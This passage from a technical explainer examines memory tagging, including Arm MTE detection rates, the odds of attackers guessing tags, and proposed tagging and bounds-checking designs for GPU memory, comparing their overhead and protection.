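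Smaller granules would close the gap, but their tags would take up much more memory. With a 4-bit tag for every byte, tags would fill a third of memory. Li and colleagues' system, NanoTag, instead gives the last granule of some allocations a deliberately wrong tag. Every access to such a granule causes a mismatch, and software checks whether the access was within bounds before letting the program continue. This raised detection of the Juliet heap overflows to 97.57%. The average slowdown on SPEC was 12.50%, compared with 11.98% for ordinary synchronous checking. NanoTag keeps the slowdown this low by checking only a sample of allocations once a program has made many of them, so it suits repeated testing better than protection against an attacker.

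### Use after free and double free

The iOS kernel's allocator changes a block's tag as soon as the kernel frees it, according to *MTE as a microscope* (Avraham and Ke, 2026), an article from the security company Jamf. Every access through a stale pointer, such as the one to Alice's prompt in the earlier example, then fails until the allocator reuses the block for another object.

Some allocators wait longer to change tags. Kaushik and colleagues note that Apple's allocator for ordinary programs changes the tags of small blocks when the program frees them, but changes those of larger blocks only at the next allocation. Until then, a stale pointer to a larger block still works. The program may read old data through it, but can't corrupt a new object because the block doesn't hold one yet.

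Once the allocator has reused Alice's old block for Bob's prompt, tags catch a read through Alice's stale pointer only if the block's new tag differs from the old one. With 16 equally likely tags, there is a 1/16 chance that the two match and Alice receives Bob's prompt. An allocator can make the first reuse safe by excluding the block's previous tag, but the old tag may come back on a later reuse.

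A double free releases the same block twice, which can make the allocator give that block to two objects. The second release uses a stale pointer, so an allocator that checks the pointer's tag is about as likely to detect a double free as a use-after-free.

Li and colleagues found that synchronous MTE caught 96.94% of Juliet's use-after-free cases and 98.45% of its double frees. The use-after-free figure is above 15/16, or 93.75%, probably because some tests access the freed block before anything reuses it. Tags may have contributed little to the double-free result. GWP-ASan, a tool that checks only a small sample of allocations, caught 98.60% of the double frees and none of the use-after-free cases, which suggests that the allocator's ordinary checks already find most double frees.

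### Errors that leave the tags matching

All parts of an allocation share one tag, so tags can't catch an overflow from one part into another. If a structure contains a user's name followed by a flag for administrator rights, an overflow from the name into the flag passes the check. When a program takes one large block from the allocator and divides it among its own objects, overflows between those objects also pass, unless the program's developers tag the objects separately.

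Tags do not catch uninitialised reads, in which a program reads a newly allocated block before writing to it and gets data left from the block's previous use. The program's pointer to the block is valid, so the tags match. MTE can still help indirectly, because it has instructions that set a granule's tag and zero the granule's memory in one step. An allocator that uses them removes the old data, although the faulty read goes unreported.

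In a type confusion, the program treats an object of one type as another, for example by reading a number as a pointer. The tag check passes as long as the access stays inside the object. If the program treats the object as a larger type, it may access memory past the object's end, and tags then catch the error as they would any other overflow.

Tags also don't catch logic errors that use only valid pointers. If a server mixes up two request numbers and sends Bob's answer to Alice, every memory access is valid, so the tag checks pass.

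The table assumes random 4-bit tags and an attacker who can neither learn the tags nor change those in pointers.

| Bug | Detection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the adjacent object | Certain if the allocator gives neighbours different tags, otherwise 15/16 | The access crosses into a granule with its own tag |
| Jump to a distant object | Probable (15/16) | The two objects may have the same tag by chance |
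| Use after free, before reuse | Certain if the allocator changes the tag on release; absent if it waits until reuse | The old pointer keeps the old tag |
| Use after free, after reuse | Probable (15/16) | The new object may get the old tag by chance |
| Double free | Probable, if the allocator checks the pointer's tag | The second release uses a stale pointer |
| Overflow within the last granule | Absent | The gap has the same tag as the object |
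| Overflow between fields of one object | Absent | All fields have the same tag |
| Uninitialised read | Absent | The pointer is valid and only the contents are wrong |
| Type confusion | Absent inside the object; as for an overflow beyond its end | The tag does not record the type |
| Logic error with valid pointers | Absent | Every access is to the intended memory |

### The odds of a blind attack

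An attacker who doesn't know the tags has a 1/16 chance of success with one attempt, and a failed attempt normally crashes the program. Many servers restart automatically, however, so the attacker can try again. If the program draws new tags each time, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (15/16)^n

The chance of at least one success in 11 attempts is 1 − 0.492, or 50.8%. The attacker's chance is higher if the tags stay the same after a restart and the attacker can choose the pointer's tag. Trying each value in turn then gives a 50% chance of success within 8 attempts and guarantees success by the 16th.

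Longer tags, which researchers have proposed for GPU memory, make guessing much slower. The last column of the next table applies if the program draws new tags after every crash.

| Tag length | Possible values | Success of one blind attempt | Attempts for at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 16 | 6.25% | 11 |
| 9 bits | 512 | 0.195% | 355 |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 0.0031% | 22,713 |

If a server took one minute to restart after each crash, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 11 minutes with 4-bit tags, about six hours with 9-bit tags and almost 16 days with 15-bit tags. An operator has a good chance of noticing thousands of crashes over two weeks, but might miss 11 crashes in 11 minutes at night.

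Reserved tags change these odds. An allocator can reserve a tag for unallocated memory and never give it to a live object, so any access there through an ordinary pointer fails. Scudo reserves tag 0 for this purpose. Noh and colleagues mention allocators that reserve a tag for their own records, which protects those records from an overflowing object. But each reserved tag leaves fewer for ordinary objects. With 15 left, a blind attempt has a 1/15 chance of success, or 6.7%.

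Alternating odd and even tags reduces the choice further, to eight of the 16 tags at each position in memory. A stale pointer then has a 1/8 chance of matching a new object at the same position, and six attempts give better than even odds of a match. Alternation guarantees that adjacent overflows are caught, but it doubles the chance of missing a use-after-free once the memory has been reallocated.

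*Color My World* (Liljestrand, Chinea and colleagues, 2022) describes an optional MTE setting that makes the processor skip the check for every pointer with tag 0. If a program runs with this setting, an attacker who can overwrite a whole pointer can bypass the check by setting the pointer's tag to 0, without having to guess the right tag.

Gorter and colleagues conclude that programs which survive crashes are easy targets for repeated guessing, because there are few tags to try. Their examples include servers, browsers and the Linux kernel, which can continue after some internal errors. Noh and colleagues think random tags are still valuable because they make attacks unreliable and visible. Spyware that repeatedly crashes a phone alerts the victim, and the crash reports can lead the developer to the bug. Such spyware can cost millions of dollars, and its sellers need to use it many times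 to recover that cost.

Each argument holds for a different kind of target. Spyware on a phone may have to succeed the first time, and if it has to match three separate 4-bit tags, its chance is 1/4,096. A server that restarts automatically gives the attacker many more attempts, so 4-bit tags protect it only if someone investigates the crashes or the system stops restarting after a few of them. These odds apply only when the attacker guesses the tags blindly. Brand (2023), of Google's Project Zero, warns that random tags can't offer a firm probabilistic guarantee where an attacker can learn them through a side channel.

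### Microsoft's count of real vulnerabilities

The value of tags also depends on how common each type of bug is. Kaushik and colleagues cite an analysis by Microsoft of the memory-safety vulnerabilities in its own products:

| Type of vulnerability | Share | Protection from tags |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun into adjacent heap memory | about 13% | Certain |
| Use after free | about 26% | Probable |
| Access to non-adjacent heap memory | about 27% | Probable |

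The original is *Security Analysis of Memory Tagging* (2020), by Bialek, Johnson, Miller and Chen of Microsoft. The figures appear to cover 2015 to 2019. *xTag* (2022), a paper on software tags for Intel processors, gives that period for Microsoft's 26% and reports 557 use-after-free vulnerabilities. Yearly counts in a 2020 talk by Miller add up to about 560 for the same five years.

Suppose that an attacker had one blind attempt at each vulnerability. Tags would stop all of the adjacent overruns and 15/16 of the other two types, which comes to about 63% of the total:

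13 + 15/16 × (26 + 27) = 62.7

The three types don't cover 34% of the vulnerabilities. Tags would probably miss many of these, since Miller ranked type confusion and uninitialised memory as the most common causes after out-of-bounds heap accesses and use-after-free. The 63% is also a best case, as it holds only if the allocator always gives neighbouring allocations different tags and still has all 16 tags available for everything else.

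Only the 13% would remain protected from an attacker who can try repeatedly. The mix of bugs varies between programs. *Memory Tagging* (Partap and Boneh, 2022) reports that about 33% of 912 serious bugs in Chromium since 2015 were spatial errors and 36% were temporal. Neither count covers GPU kernels, which may have a different mix because they often work on a few large arrays and allocate memory less frequently.

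### Fixed tags instead of random ones

Some researchers assign tags by a fixed rule instead of at random, so that the protection doesn't depend on luck or secrecy. Gorter and colleagues' design, StickyTags, puts objects of similar size into the same region of memory, which it divides into equal slots. It tags the slots from 0 to 15 in a repeating sequence, so the 15 slots on each side of an object have tags different from its own.

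A 40-byte buffer occupies a 48-byte slot, so the protected distance is 15 × 48 = 720 bytes in each direction. The distance is 240 bytes for the smallest slots (16 bytes) and 3.75 MB for the largest. An overflow that starts in the object and stays within this distance never reaches a slot with a matching tag, even if the attacker knows every tag.

This covers many errors that reach only a limited distance. A type confusion can overrun an object by at most the difference in size between the two types. In SPEC CPU 2006, 94% of structure types were no larger than 256 bytes, so the 240-byte distance is enough for them even when the program treats a 16-byte object as one of them. Gorter and colleagues also tested StickyTags on eight known overflow vulnerabilities in real programs, and it detected all eight attacks. They concluded that seven of the bugs could not get past it whatever input the attacker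 chose, but they could not establish how far the eighth might reach.

However, the pattern repeats every 16 slots, so a jump of 768 bytes from the 40-byte buffer always reaches a slot with the same tag. An attacker who can choose the distance therefore succeeds every time, whereas random tags would stop 15 out of 16 blind attempts.

StickyTags also gives up protection against use-after-free. A slot keeps its tag when one object replaces another, so Alice's stale pointer always matches the tag on Bob's prompt if both use the same slot. This is a serious loss given how common temporal errors are at Microsoft and in Chromium. In return, the program doesn't have to rewrite tags at every allocation. This reduced the average slowdown on a Pixel 8 to 4.0%, compared with 20.2% for existing random tagging of both the heap and the stack, which holds functions' short-lived local variables. StickyTags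 increased memory use by 15.7%.

Gorter and colleagues also tried a compromise, with fixed tags on the stack and random tags on the heap. It caused a 7.5% slowdown and detected Juliet's use-after-free cases. It suits cases where the attacker can neither guess repeatedly nor learn the tags.

*Color My World* addresses a stronger attacker, who can read all of a program's memory, including the tags, and overwrite pointers. The compiler first finds the stack objects that it can prove safe, meaning that no pointer to them can ever go out of bounds. Their tags start with a 1 bit, and the tags of all other objects start with a 0.

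The compiler then guards against forged pointers by adding code that sets the first bit of a pointer's tag to 0 whenever the program loads the pointer from a place where an attacker could have changed it. Whatever tag the attacker wrote, the loaded pointer can reach only unsafe objects. The scheme also restores a pointer's tag after arithmetic, so that a very large index can't change the tag.

Liljestrand and colleagues can therefore guarantee that memory errors elsewhere in the program don't change the safe objects. They can't guarantee this for unsafe objects. The scheme gives adjacent objects different tags to stop byte-by-byte overflows, but an attacker with a forged pointer can still move from one unsafe object to another. The amount of protection depends on how many objects the compiler can prove safe. Developers must also recompile the program. Before chips with MTE were available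 to them, the researchers estimated that the scheme would slow programs by an average of 13.6% and increase code size by 21.7%.

### Bugs found on phones

Tags have exposed bugs that other methods missed. Kaushik and colleagues mention use-after-free bugs that synchronous checking found on the Pixel 8, and Li and colleagues say MTE helped catch a vulnerability that Google registered as CVE-2024-23694.

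Avraham and Ke give the most detailed account. In June 2026 they described a kernel crash on an iPhone 17 Pro running iOS 26.4, which they traced to a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of two threads) in the networking code. One thread looked up an object, released the lock on the list that contained it, and then waited for a lock on the object itself. Meanwhile, a second thread, which held that lock, freed the object. When the first thread continued, it used a pointer with tag 6, but the allocator had changed the memory's tag to 7. The processor stopped the access, and the crash report recorded both tags and the instruction responsible.

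On a phone without MTE, the same error would have caused no visible failure. The iOS kernel fills freed memory with zeros, so the first thread would have read a zero, taken it to mean an option was off, and finished normally. Testers usually look for such bugs by running a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs and waiting for it to crash, a method that would have missed this one.

The evidence comes from one crash report, which Avraham and Ke used to reconstruct the sequence of events. They wrote a program to trigger the race again and expected it to crash an MTE phone eventually, but they don't report that it did. They also say the bug is exploitable on older phones, but they don't demonstrate an attack, and the harmless read of a zero they describe doesn't show that one is possible. The crash is still good evidence that tags can reveal temporal errors in heavily tested software.

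Some developers see such crashes as false alarms. In *Xcode 26.x + iOS 26.x MTE Compatibility Feedback* (2026), a complaint on Apple's website, an app developer blames MTE for crashes in custom memory pools and in ordinary operations such as enlarging an array. The developer gives no code that would let others check this. Some of the crashes may come from real bugs, since a program that enlarges an array and then uses a pointer to its old location commits a use-after-free error.

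Tagging can also raise false alarms. Gorter and colleagues found that two SPEC programs crashed under LLVM's stack tagging because they accessed tagged memory through untagged pointers. Heap tagging has done better in tests, and in Li and colleagues' experiments it raised no alarms on Juliet's correct programs.

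## How can tags be added to GPU memory?

Buffer overflows like those found in GPU benchmarks can let attackers sabotage an AI model, as the Mind Control attack of 2021 showed. *cuCatch* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023) describes how the attackers used an overflow in deep-learning code to overwrite a function pointer and take control of the program. They then injected their own code and disabled the GPU functions that made the model's main decisions, which made its predictions less accurate.

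Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, tested how an NVIDIA GPU reacts to an overflow. They allocated two 64-byte buffers, A and B, which began 512 bytes apart, and ran a kernel that wrote past the end of A:

| Distance from the start of A | Result |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | No effect, because the space before B is unused |
| 512 bytes | The write succeeds and reaches B |
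| 2 MB | The kernel stops with an error |

The last result is consistent with the 2 MB pages that NVIDIA's driver uses. The buffers were in memory that the GPU shares with the CPU, and the CPU could read the false values, so an overflow in a GPU kernel can also give the host program wrong data. If A and B had different tags, a tag check would stop the second write.

### Why a CPU design does not transfer directly

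Tags take up memory that GPU users can't easily replace. MTE's tags take up 3% of memory, and longer tags take up more. A 16-bit tag for every 32 bytes would take up about 6%, or 10.6 GB on a B200 with 180 GB.

The extra memory traffic from tags may matter more than the space they take up. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Let-Me-In* that memory bandwidth is often the main bottleneck in GPU programs. GPUs also access main memory at least 32 bytes at a time, so a kernel that reads small amounts of data from scattered places may have to read another 32 bytes each time to get a 4-bit tag.

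*Implicit Memory Tagging* (Sullivan, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2023) simulated reserved tag storage on an NVIDIA GV100, using recordings of 193 workloads. With the same amount of tag storage as MTE, the machine-learning programs in the MLPerf benchmark slowed down by 1.8% on average and 14% at worst, and scientific programs by 3.7% on average and 32% at worst. With a 16-bit tag for every 32 bytes, the worst slowdowns rose to 21% for the machine-learning programs and 43% for the scientific ones.

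A GPU also has several kinds of memory, with addresses of different lengths. Global memory has 64-bit addresses, which leave room for a pointer tag. The scratchpad and each thread's private local memory, which holds its stack, have 24-bit addresses with no spare upper bits. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, allows "generic" pointers that can refer to any of the three, so it may be impossible to tell which kind of memory a pointer refers to until the program runs.

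In other ways, GPU programs are easier to protect. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 kernels from real applications and found that only about 6% of the instructions accessed global memory. Allocations were mostly large, and no kernel used more than seven at a time. A GPU can run one group of threads while another waits for memory, so a check that takes a few extra cycles often causes no delay. A GPU design can therefore use slow checks but should avoid extra memory traffic.

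### A tag inside the error-correcting code

Implicit Memory Tagging (IMT), a design by NVIDIA researchers, gives each 32 bytes of GPU memory a tag without storing the tag. It relies on the error-correcting code (ECC) that data-centre GPUs already use. HBM3, a type of memory common in AI accelerators, provides 2 bytes of ECC for every 32 bytes of data.

Normally, the hardware computes check bits from the data when it writes and computes them again when it reads. If the two differ, a bit has changed. IMT computes the check bits from the data and the tag together, but writes only the data and the check bits to memory. On a read, it repeats the computation with the tag from the pointer. If that tag is wrong, the new check bits don't match the stored ones.

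The basic idea dates from the early 1980s, but earlier versions either allowed only short tags or missed some wrong ones. Sullivan and colleagues found codes that allow the longest possible tag and detect every wrong tag as long as the data is intact.

A table of zeros and ones, the parity-check matrix, defines such a code:

H = [ T | D | I ]

The matrix has R rows, one for each check bit. T has a column for each of the TS tag bits, D has a column for each of the K data bits, and I, the identity matrix, has a column for each check bit. The hardware computes the check bits by XORing the columns of T and D whose tag or data bit is 1. XOR is addition without carrying (1 + 1 = 0).

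A miniature code with a 3-bit tag, 4 data bits and 4 check bits shows how this works:

```
   T         D          I
 1 0 0    1 1 1 0    1 0 0 0
 1 1 0    1 1 0 1    0 1 0 0
 0 1 1    1 0 1 1    0 0 1 0
 0 0 1    0 1 1 1    0 0 0 1
```

Suppose the tag is 101 and the data is 1000. The hardware combines the first and third columns of T with the first column of D:

1100 XOR 0011 XOR 1110 = 0001

Memory now holds the data 1000 and the check bits 0001, but not the tag. On a read, the hardware recomputes the check bits and XORs them with the stored ones. The result is called the syndrome. A syndrome of 0000 means everything matches.

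| Read | New check bits | Syndrome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag 101, data intact | 0001 | 0000 | Allows the access |
| Tag 100, data intact | 0010 | 0011 | Reports a wrong tag |
| Tag 101, first data bit flipped | 1111 | 1110 | Repairs the first data bit |

A wrong tag must never produce a syndrome of zero. The syndrome is the XOR of the columns of T for the bits where the wrong tag and the correct one differ, so the columns of T must be linearly independent, meaning that no nonempty set of them XORs to zero.

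The code must still repair single flipped bits. A flipped bit produces a syndrome equal to its own column in D or I. The hardware can identify the bit if all these columns are different and none equals a combination of T's columns. If a column did equal such a combination, the hardware could treat a wrong tag as a flipped bit, change correct data, and allow the access.

Sullivan and colleagues meet this condition by giving every column of T an even number of ones and every column of D and I an odd number. Any combination of T's columns also has an even number of ones, so a wrong tag can never look like a single flipped bit.

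The number of available syndromes limits the length of the tag. R check bits can form 2^R − 1 syndromes other than zero. The code needs 2^TS − 1 of them for wrong tags, one for each way in which two tags can differ, and K + R for single flipped bits:

(2^TS − 1) + (K + R) ≤ 2^R − 1

This gives the maximum tag length:

TS ≤ floor(log2(2^R − K − R))

For 32 bytes of data, K is 256. A code that repairs one flipped bit and detects two needs at least 10 check bits, while HBM3 has room for 16:

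- R = 10: log2(1,024 − 256 − 10) = log2(758) ≈ 9.57, so the tag can have 9 bits.
- R = 16: log2(65,536 − 256 − 16) = log2(65,264) ≈ 15.99, so the tag can have 15 bits.

The even-and-odd construction reaches both tag-length limits. Both exceed MTE's 4 bits, so an attacker would need far more attempts to guess a tag than under MTE.

### How the tag moves through the GPU

The GPUs that Sullivan and colleagues consider use addresses of up to 49 bits, which leaves 15 bits of a 64-bit pointer free for the tag. The GPU needs wider address lines to carry the tag to the level-2 cache, where it performs some operations directly.

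The check bits stay with the data as it moves through the caches, and the GPU checks them shortly before it uses the data. When a cache later writes changed data back to main memory, it has to pass on the existing check bits, because it no longer has a pointer to supply the tag needed to compute new ones. For the same reason, IMT has no reliable counterpart to MTE's LDG instruction, which reads a stored tag.

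IMT requires no additional memory reads or storage, so Sullivan and colleagues report no slowdown beyond that of ECC itself. They infer this from the design, and nobody has reported measurements on a chip with IMT. *Let-Me-In* lists a slowdown of 2.69% for IMT in a comparison of designs, which conflicts with the IMT paper. When Sullivan and colleagues designed the circuits with standard engineering software, the ECC encoders and decoders grew by about 5% to 11%, with no added delay.

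A designer could instead use 4 of the 16 check bits to store an ordinary tag, but Sullivan and colleagues estimate that this would make undetected data corruption 15.8 times as likely. In their tests with software decoders, IMT corrected every single-bit error and detected every double-bit error, as the same code does without tags.

However, two flipped bits produce an even syndrome, so the hardware reports them as a wrong tag. After every mismatch, the GPU must therefore stop the program or return it to an earlier, undamaged state. If the GPU let the program continue, as MTE's asynchronous mode does, the program might use corrupted data.

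The driver can find the real cause of an error afterwards if it keeps a list of each allocation's tag. It works out the stored tag from the syndrome and compares it with the listed tag and the pointer's tag. If the listed tag matches the stored tag but not the pointer's, the program used a wrong tag. If the listed tag matches the pointer's, the memory was faulty.

IMT never reports a wrong tag as a memory fault when the data is intact. GPUs permanently stop using memory that appears faulty, so an attacker who could disguise wrong tags as faults could make a GPU discard healthy memory.

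### Objections to Implicit Memory Tagging

Three of IMT's four designers later worked on GPUArmor, and the GPUArmor paper criticises IMT on two points. The first is its 32-byte granule. A 40-byte buffer occupies two granules, or 64 bytes, so an overflow into the last 24 bytes passes the check. Under MTE, the gap would be only 8 bytes.

The larger granule wastes little memory in practice. In the workloads that used more than 1 MB, Sullivan and colleagues found that rounding allocations up to 32 bytes increased memory use by 0.21% on average and 1.8% at most.

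The second objection is that the check can fail if the pointer has the wrong tag and the data contains a flipped bit. This is extremely unlikely by accident, but Ibn Ziad and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to flip bits deliberately, even in memory with ECC. Sullivan and colleagues leave such attacks out of their threat model.

A wrong tag is much more likely to pass alongside a flipped bit when there are fewer check bits. A wrong tag produces an even syndrome, and one flipped bit makes it odd. If the odd syndrome matches that of a single-bit error, the hardware "repairs" that bit, which may have been correct, and allows the access. With 10 check bits, 266 of the 512 odd syndromes match single-bit errors, so a random wrong tag combined with one flipped bit has about a 52% chance of passing. With 16 check bits, only 272 of 32,768 match, and the chance is about 0.8%. Using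 16 check bits is therefore the better choice for an operator worried about deliberate bit flips, even if 9-bit tags would be long enough.

IMT also depends on ECC, which Lee and colleagues say most consumer GPUs lack. Some GPUs that have ECC store the check bits in ordinary memory. Sullivan and colleagues found that an NVIDIA T4 had 6.25% less memory available with ECC on. On such GPUs, an operator who has left ECC off would lose some memory by turning it on for IMT.

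Newer computers with 57-bit addresses leave only seven upper bits free in a pointer. IMT could still use a 7-bit tag, but the chance of missing a random wrong tag would rise to about 1 in 128.

### One record for each allocation

LAK ("lock and key"), a 2022 design by Zhang and Hou, stores its tags in a reserved part of GPU memory. This is closest to Arm's reference design. Ibn Ziad and colleagues simulated LAK on their 28 kernels and found an average slowdown of 10%, with a maximum of 42.1%. They attribute the slowdown to the tags, which increased memory bandwidth use by 20%. Their paper gives the tag length as 8 bits in some places and 4 in another, but the 3.25% storage overhead it reports is more consistent with 4 bits for every 16 bytes.

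The 10% is much higher than the averages that Sullivan and colleagues found for a similar design, probably in part because of the choice of programs. Ten of the 28 kernels come from LAMMPS and AMBER, two molecular simulation programs that also had the most severe slowdowns in the IMT study. The MLPerf average of 1.8% is probably a better guide for AI workloads.

GPUArmor stores a large allocation's tag once instead of repeating it throughout the allocation. With a 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes, a 32 KB array would need 1 KB of identical tags. GPUArmor instead keeps one 32-byte record with the array's start address, size and tag, plus links to other records. The records form a search tree, so the hardware can find the right one without reading them all.

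A version called GPUArmor-Binary works with existing programs. For each access to global memory, the hardware does the following:

```
find the record whose range contains the address
if there is no such record: report an error
if record.tag != pointer.tag: report an error
otherwise allow the access
```

Searching the tree for every access would be slow, so each multiprocessor keeps the eight most recently used records in a cache. This is enough for most kernels because they use few allocations at a time. In simulation, GPUArmor-Binary slowed the 28 kernels by 2.2% on average and 18.1% at most, and its records took up less than 0.001% of the memory the programs used.

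The full version of GPUArmor requires developers to recompile their programs. The compiler looks for the original pointer from which the program calculated an address, and the hardware checks the address against the bounds of that pointer's allocation. If a program calculates an address far beyond the end of `scores`, the hardware compares it with the bounds of `scores`, so the access fails even if the object there has the same tag.

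The compiler could trace the pointer back to the start of its allocation for 55.5% of the checks. For another 36%, it found some other address inside the allocation, which usually works too. The remaining 8.5% relied on tags alone. With seven-bit tags, these checks have a 99.2% chance of detecting an access to the wrong live object.

The full version slowed the kernels by 8% on average. About 6 percentage points of this came from instructions that interfered with the compiler's usual optimisations, and Ibn Ziad and colleagues think better compiler engineering could recover most of it.

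The small cache also works less well when a program uses many allocations at once. In a worst-case test, neighbouring threads each accessed a different object out of 1,024. The full version slowed the program by 65%, or by 39% with a cache of 32 records.

Programs that divide large blocks among their own objects are as much of a problem here as they are for MTE. PyTorch, for example, usually gets large blocks from CUDA and divides them among its tensors. To catch an overflow from one tensor into the next, it would have to create a separate GPUArmor record or set a separate IMT tag for each tensor.

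### Bounds in a table or in the pointer

The 2022 paper that tested overflows on an NVIDIA GPU also proposed a defence, GPUShield. The driver gives each buffer a random identifier and stores it, encrypted, in the upper bits of the pointer. Before the kernel starts, the driver also writes each buffer's bounds to a table. The hardware uses the identifier to look up the bounds and compares them with the lowest and highest addresses that a group of threads requests, so one check can cover the whole group.

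GPUShield blocks accesses at any distance outside a buffer. But it does not detect use-after-free errors, and its bounds table can't change while a kernel runs. All the memory that a kernel allocates for itself shares one entry in the table, so GPUShield also misses overflows between objects in that memory.

Lee and colleagues designed GPUShield for programs with few buffers. The 145 benchmarks they examined used 6.5 buffers on average and 34 at most. However, three kernels in the GPUArmor study had more than 1,000 live allocations. With 57-bit addresses, a pointer has seven free bits, which can identify only 128 allocations.

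GPUShield's average slowdown was 0.8% in simulation, but some programs slow down much more. In the Let-Me-In (LMI) paper's simulations of GPUShield, a program that aligns DNA sequences slowed down by 42.5% and LSTM, a neural network for sequences, by 24%. In these programs, the hardware often found the data in its cache but had to fetch the bounds from elsewhere.

LMI avoids such delays because the pointer contains the size of the buffer. It rounds each allocation up to a power of two, from 256 bytes to 256 GB, and places it at an address that is a multiple of the rounded size. Five bits are then enough to record the size, and the hardware can work out the start of the buffer from the pointer.

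For example, a 256-byte buffer at address `0x12345600` ends at `0x123456ff`. Only the last two digits may change while a pointer stays inside the buffer. If the program increases the pointer to `0x12345700`, the hardware detects that another digit has changed and sets the size field to zero. The program stops only if it then uses the pointer to access memory. This avoids false alarms, because many loops move a pointer just past the end of an array without using it there.

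In simulation, LMI slowed programs by 0.22% on average. Its designers say it would catch overflows in global memory, on the stack and in the scratchpad. However, it protects scratchpad memory that a program requests at launch only as a single block, so it misses overflows that stay inside that block. It also misses overflows into the space added when an allocation's size is rounded up.

LMI's main drawback is the memory lost to rounding up buffer sizes. Memory use rose by 18.73% on average, but two benchmarks needed 85.9% and 92.9% more because their buffers were slightly larger than a power of two. A 33 GB array of model weights would need 64 GB under the same rule. This could make LMI impractical for large language models unless developers split such arrays into suitable sizes.

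LMI's protection against use-after-free is also incomplete. When a program frees a buffer, LMI invalidates the pointer used to free it, but not other copies of that pointer. If the server in the earlier example had kept a second pointer to Alice's prompt, it could still use that pointer to read Bob's prompt.

### Capabilities on a GPU

CHERI, an extension for processors developed by the University of Cambridge and partners, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may access, and permissions such as whether the program may write there. A hidden bit marks the capability as valid. This bit stays off if a program builds a capability out of ordinary data, and the hardware blocks any use of a capability whose bit is off, so capabilities can't be guessed or forged the way pointer tags can.

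Capabilities are twice as long as ordinary pointers, which seems a serious problem for a GPU. GPUs keep the working values of many thousands of threads in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CHERI-SIMT* that a simple version of CHERI increased register storage by 103%.

Most of this storage is redundant. Threads that run together often access different elements of the same array, so their addresses differ but their bounds and permissions are identical. Naylor and colleagues stored the shared part once for each group of threads, which reduced the extra register storage to 14%. They expect a compiler could reduce it to 7% by limiting how many registers hold capabilities.

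CHERI slowed 14 small benchmarks by an average of 1.6%. The benchmarks needed recompiling but no code changes. For comparison, Naylor and colleagues rewrote them in Rust, a language that checks bounds in software. The bounds checks alone slowed the programs by 34%.

The researchers ran these tests on a working prototype, which makes the evidence more direct than a simulation. But they built the prototype on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other chips. It had one multiprocessor and no data caches, while a B200 has well over a hundred multiprocessors and a complex memory system. Adding CHERI also increased the prototype's logic by about 18%. Naylor and colleagues expect a smaller percentage increase on a commercial GPU, because it already has more circuitry for other functions. They tested protection against overflows and left use-after-free errors for later work.

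### What runs on GPUs today

As of December 2026, no accelerator on sale appears to check memory tags in its own memory. Lu, Zhang and colleagues write in *CuSafe* that existing protections are either too slow for practical use or need hardware or software that ordinary GPUs lack. NVIDIA's researchers have published IMT and GPUArmor, but neither paper announces a product. A manufacturer could have built in undocumented tag checks, but developers would have no way to use them.

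Developers can still check for errors using software such as NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which adds checks to a program while it runs. The LMI paper reports that programs took about 33 times as long with it on average, so it is suitable only for tests.

cuCatch, also from NVIDIA's researchers, is faster because the compiler adds the checks in advance and removes unnecessary ones. It combines tags with the bounds of each allocation. Its designers report an average slowdown of 19%, although the later GPUArmor study found 36% on its own set of kernels. cuCatch also stores 4 bytes of information for every 32 bytes of data, which increases memory use by 12.5%.

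CuSafe runs on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. It stores each buffer's bounds next to the buffer and puts a tag in the pointer. It slowed 44 programs by an average of 13% and increased memory use by 0.3%. The programs included the language models LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, so these results are more relevant to AI servers than results from scientific benchmarks. Lu and colleagues also tested 33 programs with memory errors and report that CuSafe detected more of them than other GPU tools.

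A 13% slowdown is acceptable in tests, but an operator with thousands of GPUs would need many more to make up for it. Reported overheads for the hardware designs are much lower, but most come from simulations. The slowdowns in the table are averages over different sets of programs, so small differences between them mean little. Each figure comes from the design's own paper, except LAK's, which comes from the GPUArmor study.

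| Design | Extra memory | Overflows into other objects | Use after free | Slowdown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMT | None with ECC already on | Probable | Probable | None | Calculation, software decoders and circuit design |
| LAK | About 3% | Probable | Probable | 10% | Simulation |
| GPUArmor-Binary | Under 0.001% | Probable | Probable | 2.2% | Simulation |
| GPUArmor | Under 0.001% | Certain for most accesses | Probable | 8% | Simulation |
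| GPUShield | One table entry per buffer | Certain for buffers passed to the kernel | Absent | 0.8% | Simulation |
| LMI | 18.7% | Certain for most kinds of memory | Only through the freed pointer | 0.2% | Simulation |
| CHERI | Pointers twice as long | Certain | Not tested | 1.6% | FPGA prototype |
| cuCatch | 12.5% | Certain or probable | Certain or probable | 19% | Software for existing GPUs |
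| CuSafe | 0.3% | Detected in tests | Detected in tests | 13% | Software on existing GPUs |

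## Can tags contain code that is itself hostile?

MTE and the GPU tagging designs above are meant for honest programs that have bugs. A hostile program can use ordinary arithmetic to change bits 56 to 59 of a pointer, giving it any of the 16 tags. It can also use STG to change the memory's tag, or make a system call that turns off tag checks. Under IMT, a tenant's own GPU kernel could similarly calculate a pointer with any of the 32,768 possible tags. Page tables would still keep it out of other tenants' memory, but the tags would add little protection.

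Page tables don't help when trusted and untrusted code share one address space. Developers often choose this arrangement for speed. *Complets* (Sartakov, 2026) explains that separate processes communicate through the operating system's kernel, and that each move into the kernel takes time. Tags can separate code within one process, but only if something stops the untrusted code from choosing its own tags.

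### Forcing every pointer to one tag

The usual solution is software fault isolation, in which a compiler adds instructions to untrusted code to keep it within its own part of memory. The compiler has to control the address of every load and store. It also has to leave out STG and similar instructions and prevent direct system calls. Otherwise the code could turn off MTE or map the same memory again without tag checks.

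The host must then trust the compiler or check its output. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) describes a system for Arm that checks the finished machine code in a single pass. A mistake in the compiler, which is a much larger program than the checker, can break the isolation only if the checker also misses it.

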